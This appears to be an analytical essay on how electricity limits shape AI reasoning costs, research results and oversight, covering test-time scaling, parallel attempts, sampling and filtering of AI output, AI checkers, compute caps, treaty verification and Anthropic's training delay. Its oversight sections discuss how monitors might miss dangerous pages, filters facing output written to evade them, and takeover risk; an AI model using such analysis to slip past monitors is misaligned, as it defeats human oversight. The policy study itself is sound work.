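From the first row to the last, the number of tokens rises 5.8-fold and the energy per token 4.4-fold, so the energy per answer rises 25-fold, while accuracy rises 15-fold. Each extra percentage point of accuracy takes about 19 joules at the start of the table and 99 at the end. Accuracy per joule is highest at 4,063 tokens, where the model still gets most of the questions wrong.

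These energies are predictions. The team fitted the formula to measurements on a single H100 with outputs of up to 4,096 tokens, so the last three rows are extrapolations. Within the measured range, the formula's average error was 12%.

If the trend continued to 30,000 tokens, an answer would use about 15 times as many tokens and 150 times as much energy as in the first row. If the task can be split, ten separate chains of 3,000 tokens would use only about an eighth as much energy as one chain of 30,000.

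Energy per token probably rises less steeply with length for large models. A small model has few weights to read, so its history soon accounts for most of the memory traffic. When answers were 11 times as long, the 32-billion-parameter model that Chung and colleagues tested used only 1.5 to 2.1 times the energy per token. But histories can grow much longer than in these tests. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model uses 0.20 joules to write one more token when the history is 5,000 tokens, and 2.35 joules when it is 68,000 tokens, as in a typical coding request.

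Eventually more thinking stops helping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on search tasks with increasing limits on the length of its history. The last statistically clear gain came at 112,000 tokens. Extra thinking can also make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks how a model changes its answers as it reasons longer, to separate helpful changes from harmful ones.

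A better model can raise accuracy with less energy than a longer chain of reasoning. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2025) tested Llama models on multiple-choice questions, one at a time. Step-by-step reasoning nearly quadrupled the mathematics score of a 1-billion-parameter model, but raised its energy use 120- to 150-fold across subjects. The increase was so large partly because an immediate answer was a single token. An 8-billion-parameter model that answered immediately scored even higher in mathematics, and used only 35% to 65% more energy than the small model did without reasoning.

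Larger models aren't always worth their cost, though. On one set of tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, GPT-6 Astra cost about seven times as much per task as the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol ($32.98 versus $4.59) but scored only about 5% higher (0.417 versus 0.399).

### Several attempts at once

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

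**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

Rybin's blog post *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search* estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro has a 0.4% chance of solving a minor open mathematics problem in one attempt. At that rate, 250 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts would give a 98% chance.

These figures are too optimistic if the problems differ in difficulty, because an average of 0.4% could mean that the model nearly always solves a few problems and never solves the rest. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found a pattern much like this. They selected 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and had AI models try to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It resolved three more in only some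 attempts. A further 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures resolved none of them.

Parallel attempts can also save time. The six successful attempts at the same conjecture took between 5 and 19 hours, and averaged 11 hours and $159 each. If all six had started together and stopped at the first checked proof, the proof would have arrived after 5 hours, about twice as fast as the average attempt. At each attempt's hourly cost, the total would have been about $430, or 2.7 times the average cost of a single attempt.

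This works only when there is a way to tell which attempt is right. Lean checks formal proofs, but many tasks have no such test. One substitute is to pick the most common answer. When Wilhelm and colleagues did this with up to 16 answers from their small model, accuracy rose by 0% to 19% and energy use by 72% to 177%, depending on the subject.

### Waiting, and tasks that don't split

Some tasks split easily, so a thousand copies of a model can each check a different file for bugs or work on a different open problem. Other tasks are serial because each step depends on the result of the one before, as when a programmer has to see why one fix failed before trying the next. A power shortage mainly reduces the number of copies, so it slows tasks that can be split much more than serial ones.

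Neither more copies nor faster ones shorten the time spent waiting for experiments or people. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described this kind of limit in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a task's time can be sped up *s*-fold, Amdahl's law gives:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Suppose a project takes ten days, five of them spent thinking and five waiting for laboratory results and approvals. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the thinking to half a day, so the project takes 5.5 days. Thinking 1,000 times as fast cuts it to about seven minutes, but the five days of waiting remain, so faster thinking alone can never make the project more than twice as fast.

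| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how much of the original time was spent writing tokens. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, discussed earlier, wrote tokens 14 times as fast and finished tasks 5.6 times as fast, which implies that writing tokens took up about 88% of the original time. If so, even writing tokens instantly would make those tasks less than nine times as fast.

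Research can involve much more waiting. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview spent a week finding a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers, who weren't cryptography experts, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. If the whole project took five weeks, an infinitely fast model would have cut it to four.

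The same law applies to splitting work among copies, with *s* as the number of copies. If 90% of a task splits perfectly, 1,000 copies finish it about ten times as fast as one. The site uses about 100 times as much energy on the task if every copy keeps running until the end. A company that shuts down idle copies or gives them other work avoids most of the extra energy use.

### How little energy some large results took

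Token counts allow rough estimates of the energy behind some recent research results. The physics problems are the best case, because Chandra and colleagues list every kind of token. This illustration assumes 3.7 joules per token written, about half that per new input token, and Couch's estimate of 0.14 joules per cached token:

| GPT-6 Astra's tokens | Millions | Joules per token | Kilowatt-hours |
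|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.92 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| New input | 2.93 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Cached input | 33.55 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| Total for 50 problems | 37.4 | | 3.9 |

Each problem then took about 78 watt-hours, roughly half of what an expert's brain uses in an eight-hour day. Electricity for all 50 problems made up about 39 cents of the $116 cost. Even if the true energy use were ten times higher, each problem would take less than one kilowatt-hour. On the central estimate, a one-gigawatt site uses enough electricity in an hour for about 13 million such problems.

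But nobody has 13 million such problems ready. Chandra and colleagues describe theirs as calculations that extend known results with known techniques. In their experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem is too hard. Checking the answers was also difficult. The team first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions.

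OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts took more energy per result. In October 2026 the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of the problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

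According to OpenAI, each result took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this means 1 to 20 million tokens. At 3.7 joules per token, each result used between 1 and 21 kilowatt-hours. If the failed attempts used as much energy, all 4,000 problems together used between 4 and 82 megawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt site uses in 15 seconds to 5 minutes.

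Anthropic's cryptography results took longer. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, for about $100,000 at customer prices. Splitting the work among several copies of the model helped, because one copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible but another found a way to use it.

Anthropic doesn't give a token count for HAWK, but the AES attack cost about the same and took a billion output tokens. Writing those tokens took about 1 megawatt-hour at 3.7 joules per token, as much as an average American uses at home in 12 weeks. If the model reread as much text per token written as the coding agent in the Claude Code logs, the total could rise to about 11 megawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt site uses in 40 seconds.

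The HAWK result also shows why it's hard to estimate the value of extra thinking. Researchers had expected a successful attack on the smallest version of HAWK to take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new method takes about 2³⁸, so an attacker without it would have needed roughly 67 million times as much computing power to match it. Yet the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog.

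Published successes can make research look cheaper than it is. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to solve ten long-open problems at roughly $2,000. That figure excludes the cost of turning the arguments into manuscripts and formal proofs. Estimates that include failures are more useful for planning, because a company can't know in advance which attempts will succeed.

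### Problems where a power budget would bind

The Erdős conjectures are the best evidence for steeply falling returns, because Adamczewski and Bloom chose them in advance and counted the failures. With a limit of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 for about $20,000 in total. It had resolved 5 after more than $220,000 of attempts. The first two therefore cost about $10,000 each, and the next three about $67,000 each.

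Suppose every tenfold increase in spending resolved three more conjectures. If these attempts used as much electricity per dollar as the physics problems, the five solutions took about 7 megawatt-hours. The electricity a one-gigawatt site uses in a year would then be enough to resolve about 23 of the conjectures. All the electricity that AI used worldwide in 2025, about 22 times as much, would raise that to only 27.

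In this illustration, the power budget limits how many conjectures the AI resolves, but it would resolve only a few more with a much larger budget. The illustration is based on two data points, and some of the extra money was spent retrying conjectures the model had already resolved. A better model could also give a very different result. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none of the conjectures under the same $300 limit.

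Energy sets a firmer limit on searches that have no shortcut. The AES version that Anthropic studied uses a 128-bit key, so an attacker who tries every key must make 2¹²⁸ guesses. Even if each guess erased only one bit at the Landauer limit, the search would take about 280 terawatt-hours, roughly one and a half times the energy AI used in 2025. If each guess took a single 8-bit operation on a Rubin chip, the search would need the world's entire electricity supply for more than 300,000 years.

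Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break for a similar reason. The new attack still takes exponentially more work as the keys grow, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. More power barely helps with problems like these, so an AI can make progress only by finding a better method.

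## Decide whether overseers gain a margin

A person who reads four words a second for eight hours gets through about 115,000 words, or 150,000 tokens. An ordinary stream also runs at night and writes 4.3 million tokens a day at 50 tokens per second, enough to keep 28 readers busy. A fast stream at 300 tokens per second would need about 170. (The earlier figure of 7.5 readers per stream assumed people who read slightly faster and never stopped.)

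| Power for running AI | Ordinary streams | Tokens per day | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 watts | 1 | 4.3 million | 28 |
| 6.8 kilowatts | 36 | 150 million | 1,000 |
| 946 megawatts (Colossus 2) | 5 million | 22 trillion | 140 million |
| 22 gigawatts (AI worldwide, 2025) | 120 million | 500 trillion | 3.3 billion |

No plausible electricity shortage would let people read all of a large site's output. Reading everything Colossus 2 writes would take 140 million people at full power, and still 14 million if the site lost nine tenths of its electricity. Running only fast streams at full power would reduce the number to about 24 million, because the site would write fewer tokens in total. A team of 1,000 people could read everything only if the AI ran on less power than one busy server with eight H100 chips.

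### Sampling and summaries

Overseers can read a random sample instead of everything. A thousand readers could cover about one token in 140,000 from a site like Colossus 2, or 230,000 of the 32 billion 500-word pages produced there each day. If one page in 10,000 contained a certain fault, they would come across about 23 examples a day, enough to estimate roughly how common the fault is.

Random sampling is much worse at finding a rare fault. A single dangerous page would have a 1 in 140,000 chance of reaching a reader. The AI would have to write about 100,000 such pages before the readers had a 50% chance of seeing one, and they would still have to recognise it as dangerous.

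Choosing what to read helps more than hiring more readers. Suppose an automatic filter flags one page in 1,000, including 90% of the dangerous ones. If the 1,000 people read only flagged pages, the chance that they see a particular dangerous page rises 900-fold, to about 1 in 160. Without a filter, the team would need 900,000 people to get the same improvement. But the filter has to work on pages that an AI may have written to get past it.

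Summaries also save reading. If each summary is a hundredth of the length of the original, the number of readers needed falls from 140 million to 1.4 million. For 1,000 people to cover the site, each 500-word page of summary would have to cover 70 million words. The overseers would then know little beyond what the summarising AI included.

Overseers can often save the most time by checking a result and ignoring most of the work that led to it. Anthropic's model wrote a billion tokens while developing its attack on a weakened version of AES. Reading them all would take one person about 6,500 working days. The two researchers who checked the attack needed nearly a month, or about 40 working days between them, which is about 1/160 of the time. Even so, the check took about four times as long as the model's work.

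### The cost of checking compared with producing

Overseers can also use AI to check AI. The checkers then draw on the same power supply as the AI they check, so what matters is how much energy a check takes compared with the work it covers:

**share of power needed to check everything = r ÷ (1 + r)**

Here *r* is the energy used to check a piece of work divided by the energy used to produce it. If a check takes a quarter as much energy as the work, a company needs 20% of its power to check everything. That share rises to 50% if a check takes as much energy as the work, and to 91% if it takes ten times as much.

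The formula doesn't include the size of the power supply. Halving a site's power halves both the AI's work and the AI checking, so AI checkers still cover the same share of the output. Human checkers gain, because the same number of people have half as much to examine. An energy limit therefore increases the oversight margin from human checking but leaves the margin from AI checking roughly unchanged.

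A power shortage could even reduce overseers' margin if a company cut its checking first. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an invented example of how a company might divide its computing. Automatic monitors for misuse take 4%, while research to make AI more capable takes 64%. Such a company could absorb a 4% loss of power by switching off its monitors, with no loss to customers or research.

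Three kinds of check are usually cheaper than the work itself:

- Reading an answer. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens, and a checker of the same size reads them all and writes a 500-token verdict. If reading a token takes half the energy of writing one, *r* is about 0.6. Across the earlier range for reading, from 25% to 100% of the energy of writing, *r* runs from 0.35 to 1.1. If the checker reads only a final page of 667 tokens, *r* falls to about 0.17.
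- Checking a formal proof. A program such as Lean follows each step mechanically on an ordinary computer. If that takes ten minutes at 200 watts, it uses 33 watt-hours. The successful attempts at one Erdős conjecture cost $159 each on average, which is about 5 kilowatt-hours at the physics problems' ratio of electricity to price, so *r* is less than 0.01.
- Running tests on a program. Tests can take seconds for code that took an agent hours to write, and the company can rerun them after every change.

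These checks don't catch every error. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a person still has to check that the statement means what they intended. Software tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A checker that reads an answer without working through the problem may miss the same error the writer missed, and if it works through the problem, *r* rises to 1 or more.

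### Judging research

Some work can't be checked mechanically. A research proposal may look good and lead nowhere, and it can take months of research to find out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research as well as people can.

A Claude model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

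At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores match those choices an estimated 77% of the time.

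Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing 60% of the time. Almost all the other models tested scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which do well on other difficult tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

More thinking helped only a little. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more effort in both test formats. The models wrote roughly 500 to 5,000 tokens per judgement, which takes 0.5 to 5 watt-hours at 3.7 joules per token, so energy doesn't stop a company from buying better judgements.

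Collecting many judgements and taking a majority vote would improve accuracy if their errors were independent. If each judgement had a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 would be right 75% of the time and a majority of 25 would be right 85% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The models in the test gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs it affected. Voting can't remove a shared bias like this, and it doesn't improve accuracy when each judgement is right only half the time.

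People judge proposals more slowly than an AI can write them. The four researchers each spent about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion, or about 40 minutes in total. In 40 minutes, a stream that used 5,000 tokens per proposal could write 24 of them. If AI research depends on choosing between such proposals, human judgement will run short long before electricity does.

There are reasons to expect better AI judges. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who often disagree with each other, so a model with better judgement than theirs could still score low.

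### What a ceiling on quantity leaves out

An energy ceiling limits how many tokens an AI writes, but some of the work that is hardest to check takes very few tokens. GPT-6 Astra wrote only 920,000 output tokens for the 50 physics problems. One ordinary stream would write that many in about five hours, and a person could read them in six working days, but even specialists misjudged several of the answers at first. Limiting the AI to a single stream would hardly have made the answers easier to judge.

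Better models also get more done with the same power. At the fourfold annual improvement estimated earlier for chips and models together, a site limited to one gigawatt would do 16 times as much work of the same quality after two years. Models that need less computation would contribute about a ninefold gain, which might produce better tokens instead of more tokens. Overseers would then have a similar number of pages to read, but each would be harder to judge.

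A ceiling does help overseers in three ways. It limits the number of copies, so an AI can work on fewer projects at once. It slows growth, so overseers have longer to hire people and improve their tools. It also gives them a maximum volume of AI work to plan for.

Slower growth helps overseers modestly. Suppose a team can check 10% of an AI's output today and doesn't grow. If the output grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the team can check 1.6% of it after two years. If electricity limits growth to 1.7-fold a year, the rate that fits the IEA's projections, the team can check 3.5%, which is about twice that share but only about a third of the original 10%.

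On balance, overseers gain a small margin from an energy ceiling when people do the checking and the AI's output is mostly routine, but almost none when a few pages of excellent reasoning are enough to cause trouble. Better checking methods would help them more in both cases, because they lower *r* directly.

### Caps on training, research and power

Governments could set limits on purpose instead of relying on a shortage. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s to keep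 them in a monitored facility.

At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. A group that stayed below the threshold could therefore train only small models. But the same 16 chips could run about 92 ordinary streams, and reading their output would take 2,600 people.

The treaty limits how good new models can become but lets existing ones keep running. An energy ceiling does the opposite. Scher and colleagues write that if companies had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures.

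Larsen and Dean propose a limit on how a company divides its computing. In their example, the share used for research to make AI more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The shares for misuse monitors and for other research, including safety research, each rise from 4% to 11%. Customers would receive more AI output, so overseers would have more to read, but the models would improve more slowly. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up a more lasting agreement.

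Extra computing for safety could also come from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing between customers, capability research and safety research. Moving computing from customers to safety research early cut the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic version. Both results were within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. The numbers depend on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured, but the model illustrates that checkers can gain a larger share of computing even when the total supply stays fixed.

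The think tank IFP would make any slowdown conditional on a company crossing a threshold for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. Policy would then encourage the company to move people and computing from that research to uses such as new applications.

A cap on a site's watts would be the simplest limit to measure, but it would restrict checking as much as any other use of electricity. It would also weaken as chips and models improved. If efficiency improved fourfold each year, a government would have to cut the cap to a sixteenth of its original level within two years to hold the amount of work constant.

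How much would less computing slow AI research? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both researchers and computing:

**rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45**

If a company has a tenth of the computing and the same labour, progress slows by a factor of 2.8. If its researchers are AI systems that run on the same chips, labour also falls tenfold and progress slows tenfold. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up in research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half once you account for the growth in Anthropic's research computing, and that this strengthens the case for limiting research computing.

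*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the length of tasks that AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of task length, so if task length had been doubling every six months, it would then double every twelve. The result depends on the assumption that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing, which the paper describes as open to dispute.

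### How inspectors would check compliance

Large sites are hard to hide, partly because satellites can see the transmission lines that supply them. Scher and colleagues point out that aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar lines, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data centre.

Sixteen H100s in two servers draw about 17 kilowatts with cooling, too little to be noticeable from the air or on a regional grid. To find sites this small, the draft treaty relies on mandatory reporting, chip makers' sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. It would also offer to pay owners to move their chips into monitored facilities.

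Inspectors need to know what the chips are used for as well as where they are. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs an audited account of how a company uses its computing power, because the obvious way to cheat is to do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This applies even to a rule that doesn't mention computing power, such as a ban on using a new model for research.

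The AI Futures Project suggests that a company log every job on its chips, classify each as capability research or something else, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and have an outside auditor verify them. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in the full web version of their proposal that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat.

A 6% error matters less for a cap on research than for a limit on running copies. If a company hid 6% of Colossus 2's computing, most of its research would still be subject to the cap, but the hidden part could run 300,000 ordinary streams. The two forecasters admit that classifying research is also hard, because much of it improves both safety and capability.

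### Efficiency, small sites and competition

Efficiency gains weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink at the same rate. A threshold of 16 chips would fall to one chip in about two and a half years, after which inspectors would have to worry about ordinary consumer computers. The treaty therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, a restriction its drafters admit is controversial.

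Peter Barnett, one of those drafters, looked at whether limits on computing would slow such research by themselves. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimated how much computing each had taken to develop. He doubts that caps alone would slow research dramatically. But he found that the computing used to develop the more demanding innovations doubled every year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

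Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that rising efficiency lets more groups afford to train a model of a given ability, and lets each group train a better model with the resources it already has. Small groups can therefore match what large groups did in the past, while large groups move further ahead. This gives overseers some time to prepare, because the largest companies usually meet a new danger before thousands of small groups can reproduce it.

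The objection about competition is that a country or company that slows down may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, that computing power gives the country more AI researchers and faster experiments, so it could slow down and still recover its speed later. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as weak export controls or China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

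According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A shared limit would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down first, but only if each side could verify that the other was keeping to it.

### Anthropic's delay

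Anthropic has chosen to slow down in two ways, though no law or shortage forced it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

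The delay runs from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No security incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

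The company will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to improve later models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that this wait is an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei would like a law to require such a wait and suggests 60 to 90 days. He considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

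*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures achieve. The table also includes the group's estimate for a cap on research computing.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
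| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capability research | Intelligence explosion: about a year |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model probably because research continues during the delay, and the training run can use anything discovered before January. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. The estimates for waiting periods assume that the rule applies to every new model, so each generation adds to the delay. They also have wide margins of error, and because one group produced all four, a mistake in its view of AI progress would affect the whole table.

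elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would combine them. The cap slows research immediately, and the wait keeps researchers from using the newest models as those become more powerful.

Anthropic's decision might achieve more than a few days' delay in capabilities. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of the weights, and if they were stolen, no limit on Anthropic's own chips would matter. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Unlike an electricity shortage, that increases the number of people available to check AI's work.

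The 14-day wait gives overseers time with a model before it contributes to the next one. That may be too short for the hardest checks, since the attack on AES alone took nearly a month to verify. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have been long enough.
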